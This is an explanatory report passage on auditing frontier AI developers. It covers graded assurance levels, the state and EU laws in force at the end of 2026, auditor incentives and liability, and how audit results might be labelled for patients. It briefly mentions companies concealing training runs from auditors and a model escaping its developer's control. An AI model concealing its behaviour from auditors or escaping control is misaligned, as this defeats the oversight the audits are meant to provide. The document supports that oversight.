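*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits for companies whose general-purpose AI is at most a year behind the best. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. The auditors would look beyond individual models to the whole company, including how it protects data and uses AI internally. Otherwise they could approve a safe public chatbot and overlook a more dangerous model that only staff use.

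The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
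| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; training logs, incident records and staff in several departments | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; any process or decision | Highly sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the company's computers; its buildings, at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

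At Level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, an auditor tests a system through an API for three weeks and reports finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At Level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and uses statistical comparisons like those described earlier to check that customers get the same model that was audited.

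Cryptographic attestation becomes important only at the top two levels. At Level 3, the company's records of its computing would carry cryptographic proof of their origin, to help expose undisclosed training. Level 4 adds attestation by the hardware, with several independent teams checking the results. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need such audits to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

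In January 2026 they judged Level 1 achievable and Level 2 possible by mid-year. Levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027, but only with heavy investment. They recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business if audits became common. This is a reason to question the case for more audits, but less reason to doubt the limits the paper assigns to each level, because those limits make the contributors' own product look weaker.

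The British AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 are a recent example of outside assessment. The institute is a government body, so it doesn't lose a paying client if it criticises a model. It had access to a version of the model before release, and its December 2026 report covers how the model behaves in tests and how well people can monitor it. The report doesn't cover how Anthropic protects its data or decides what to release, so its scope is closer to Level 1 than to an audit of the company.

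Brundage and colleagues note that developers can still strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. An auditor should therefore state the conditions under which each finding holds, and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer apply. A digital certificate with an expiry date and a way to revoke it could do this well, as long as somebody notices when the conditions change.

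### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the requirement into law on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the annual audits become mandatory a year later.

California and New York also have laws on frontier AI. According to DLA Piper (2026), they are very similar to the Illinois law except that they don't require audits, and all three require developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but that it was dropped in later negotiations. By that account, none of the three laws requires an audit before 2028.

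According to the NYU center, auditors in Illinois will check whether a company has followed its own published plan. A developer that promises to test every model for ten dangerous abilities but tests for only nine has broken its plan, while a rival that promises to test for two and does so has kept its own. A reader who knows only which company passed could pick the less careful one, and developers have a reason to promise less.

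The clinic would also learn little about its main worry. The law's catastrophic risks involve mass casualties or major property damage, for example from weapons or from a model that escapes its developer's control. They probably don't include a chatbot telling a patient to ignore chest pain.

Other parts of the law may help uncover problems that an auditor misses. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential reporting channels and protections for employees who raise safety concerns. An employee may know about a problem that nobody mentioned in the auditor's interviews. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the law prevents local governments in Illinois from regulating AI, so a city could not add a stricter audit of its own.

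The European Union relies more on tests of models. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, those that sign the code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

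The first exception avoids repeating expensive tests on nearly identical models. But it depends partly on benchmark scores, and two models can look alike on one measure and differ greatly on another, as Google's and the resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The second exception is understandable while there are few auditors, but it can excuse a company from outside evaluation because of that shortage.

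### Making a false approval expensive

An auditor whose clients choose and pay it has the same incentive as TRUSTe. Approving a client that should fail is profitable if

F > q × L

where F is the fee, q is the chance that someone exposes the false approval, and L is what the auditor then loses in damages, penalties and future business. TRUSTe's $200,000 payment comes to less than $200 for each missed check, while a member could pay up to $7,999 a year. If an AI auditor charges $500,000 and has a 5% chance of exposure, it needs to lose at least $10 million when caught for dishonesty not to pay.

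Edelman proposed raising L by making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes if they had been negligent. Certifiers are unlikely to accept this liability voluntarily. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman noted that similar claims against financial auditors and rating agencies have had mixed success.

Liability could also make auditors too cautious. They might refuse the riskiest companies, or limit each report to a few narrow tests that they can easily defend in court. A small nonprofit couldn't pay $10 million, so it would need insurance. That could help, because the insurer would have a financial reason to check the auditor's methods. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as someone is still liable for harm.

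They would also raise q through a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Accountants' peer reviews serve a similar purpose for SOC 2 reports.

The most direct remedy is for someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, which Brundage and colleagues want at Levels 3 and 4. For lower levels, they suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Disclosure helps laypeople least, because they may learn that the developer paid but can't tell how much the payment influenced the audit.

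### What to show the public

The clinic can hire someone to read an audit report, but a patient will probably see only a symbol or a line of text beside the chatbot. The most relevant experiments for designing that symbol or text tested labels on photographs, browser icons and explanations of data protection, so they are only a rough guide to how people would understand an AI audit.

A single seal reading "Independently audited" would be the easiest to recognise, but it would probably mislead many people, as the padlock and the C2PA label did. Patients could take the seal to mean that an AI gives good medical advice when the auditor had tested only whether it would help with weapons.

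A voluntary seal could attract the least trustworthy companies, as TRUSTe's did. A compulsory audit avoids that problem because companies can't choose whether to take part. But if every large developer then displays the same seal, it no longer helps anyone choose between them, as happened with the browser padlock.

A graded label could preserve some of the differences. Letter grades were easier to understand in Forstner and colleagues' experiment, but the experiment included only As, so it can't show whether people would use a C or D correctly. The four assurance levels would make a particularly confusing grade because they measure how thorough an audit was, not how well the company did. A developer could fail a Level 3 audit and still advertise "Level 3". Even specialists misreported the level of TanStack's provenance, so patients are unlikely to distinguish the two meanings.

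Any label also needs a way to show that an audit no longer applies. People might read "audit expired" as a sign of danger when the developer had only updated its model, just as participants in Feng and colleagues' study distrusted honest posts with "invalid" credentials. "This version has not been audited yet" would be more accurate and probably less alarming.

A plain statement of scope could include what a seal or grade leaves out:

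*Outside experts tested this model for three weeks in March 2026. They found no sign that it could help with new kinds of cyberattack. They did not check its medical advice. The developer paid for the tests.*

This wording avoids technical terms and names a specific threat, as McCall and colleagues' most effective explanations did. People in that study had more trouble with limits than with features, and few people click on a label for details, so the statement should be short and give the most important limit in the main text.

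In Trattner and colleagues' experiment, partly invented details were enough to raise trust, so even a clear statement may raise trust that the company hasn't earned. Designers should test whether readers can tell a well-audited company from a poorly audited one, not just whether they like the statement or feel reassured by it.

The remaining option is to have an institution that is accountable for mistakes decide instead of the patient. A health regulator or the clinic's insurer could refuse to accept a chatbot without a recent audit that covers medical advice. Brundage and colleagues suggest strict audit requirements when governments buy AI for health care. The institution can read the full report, compare it with others and demand more evidence, none of which a patient can do from a label. Chrome similarly refuses to let users bypass certificate warnings on some sites. The drawback in both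 cases is that a mistake affects everyone who relies on the decision.

It also works only if the institution really is liable. For this to work, the clinic's patients need to know which organisation checked the chatbot, whom to complain to, and whether that organisation will pay if its approval was careless, but they don't need to understand assurance levels.
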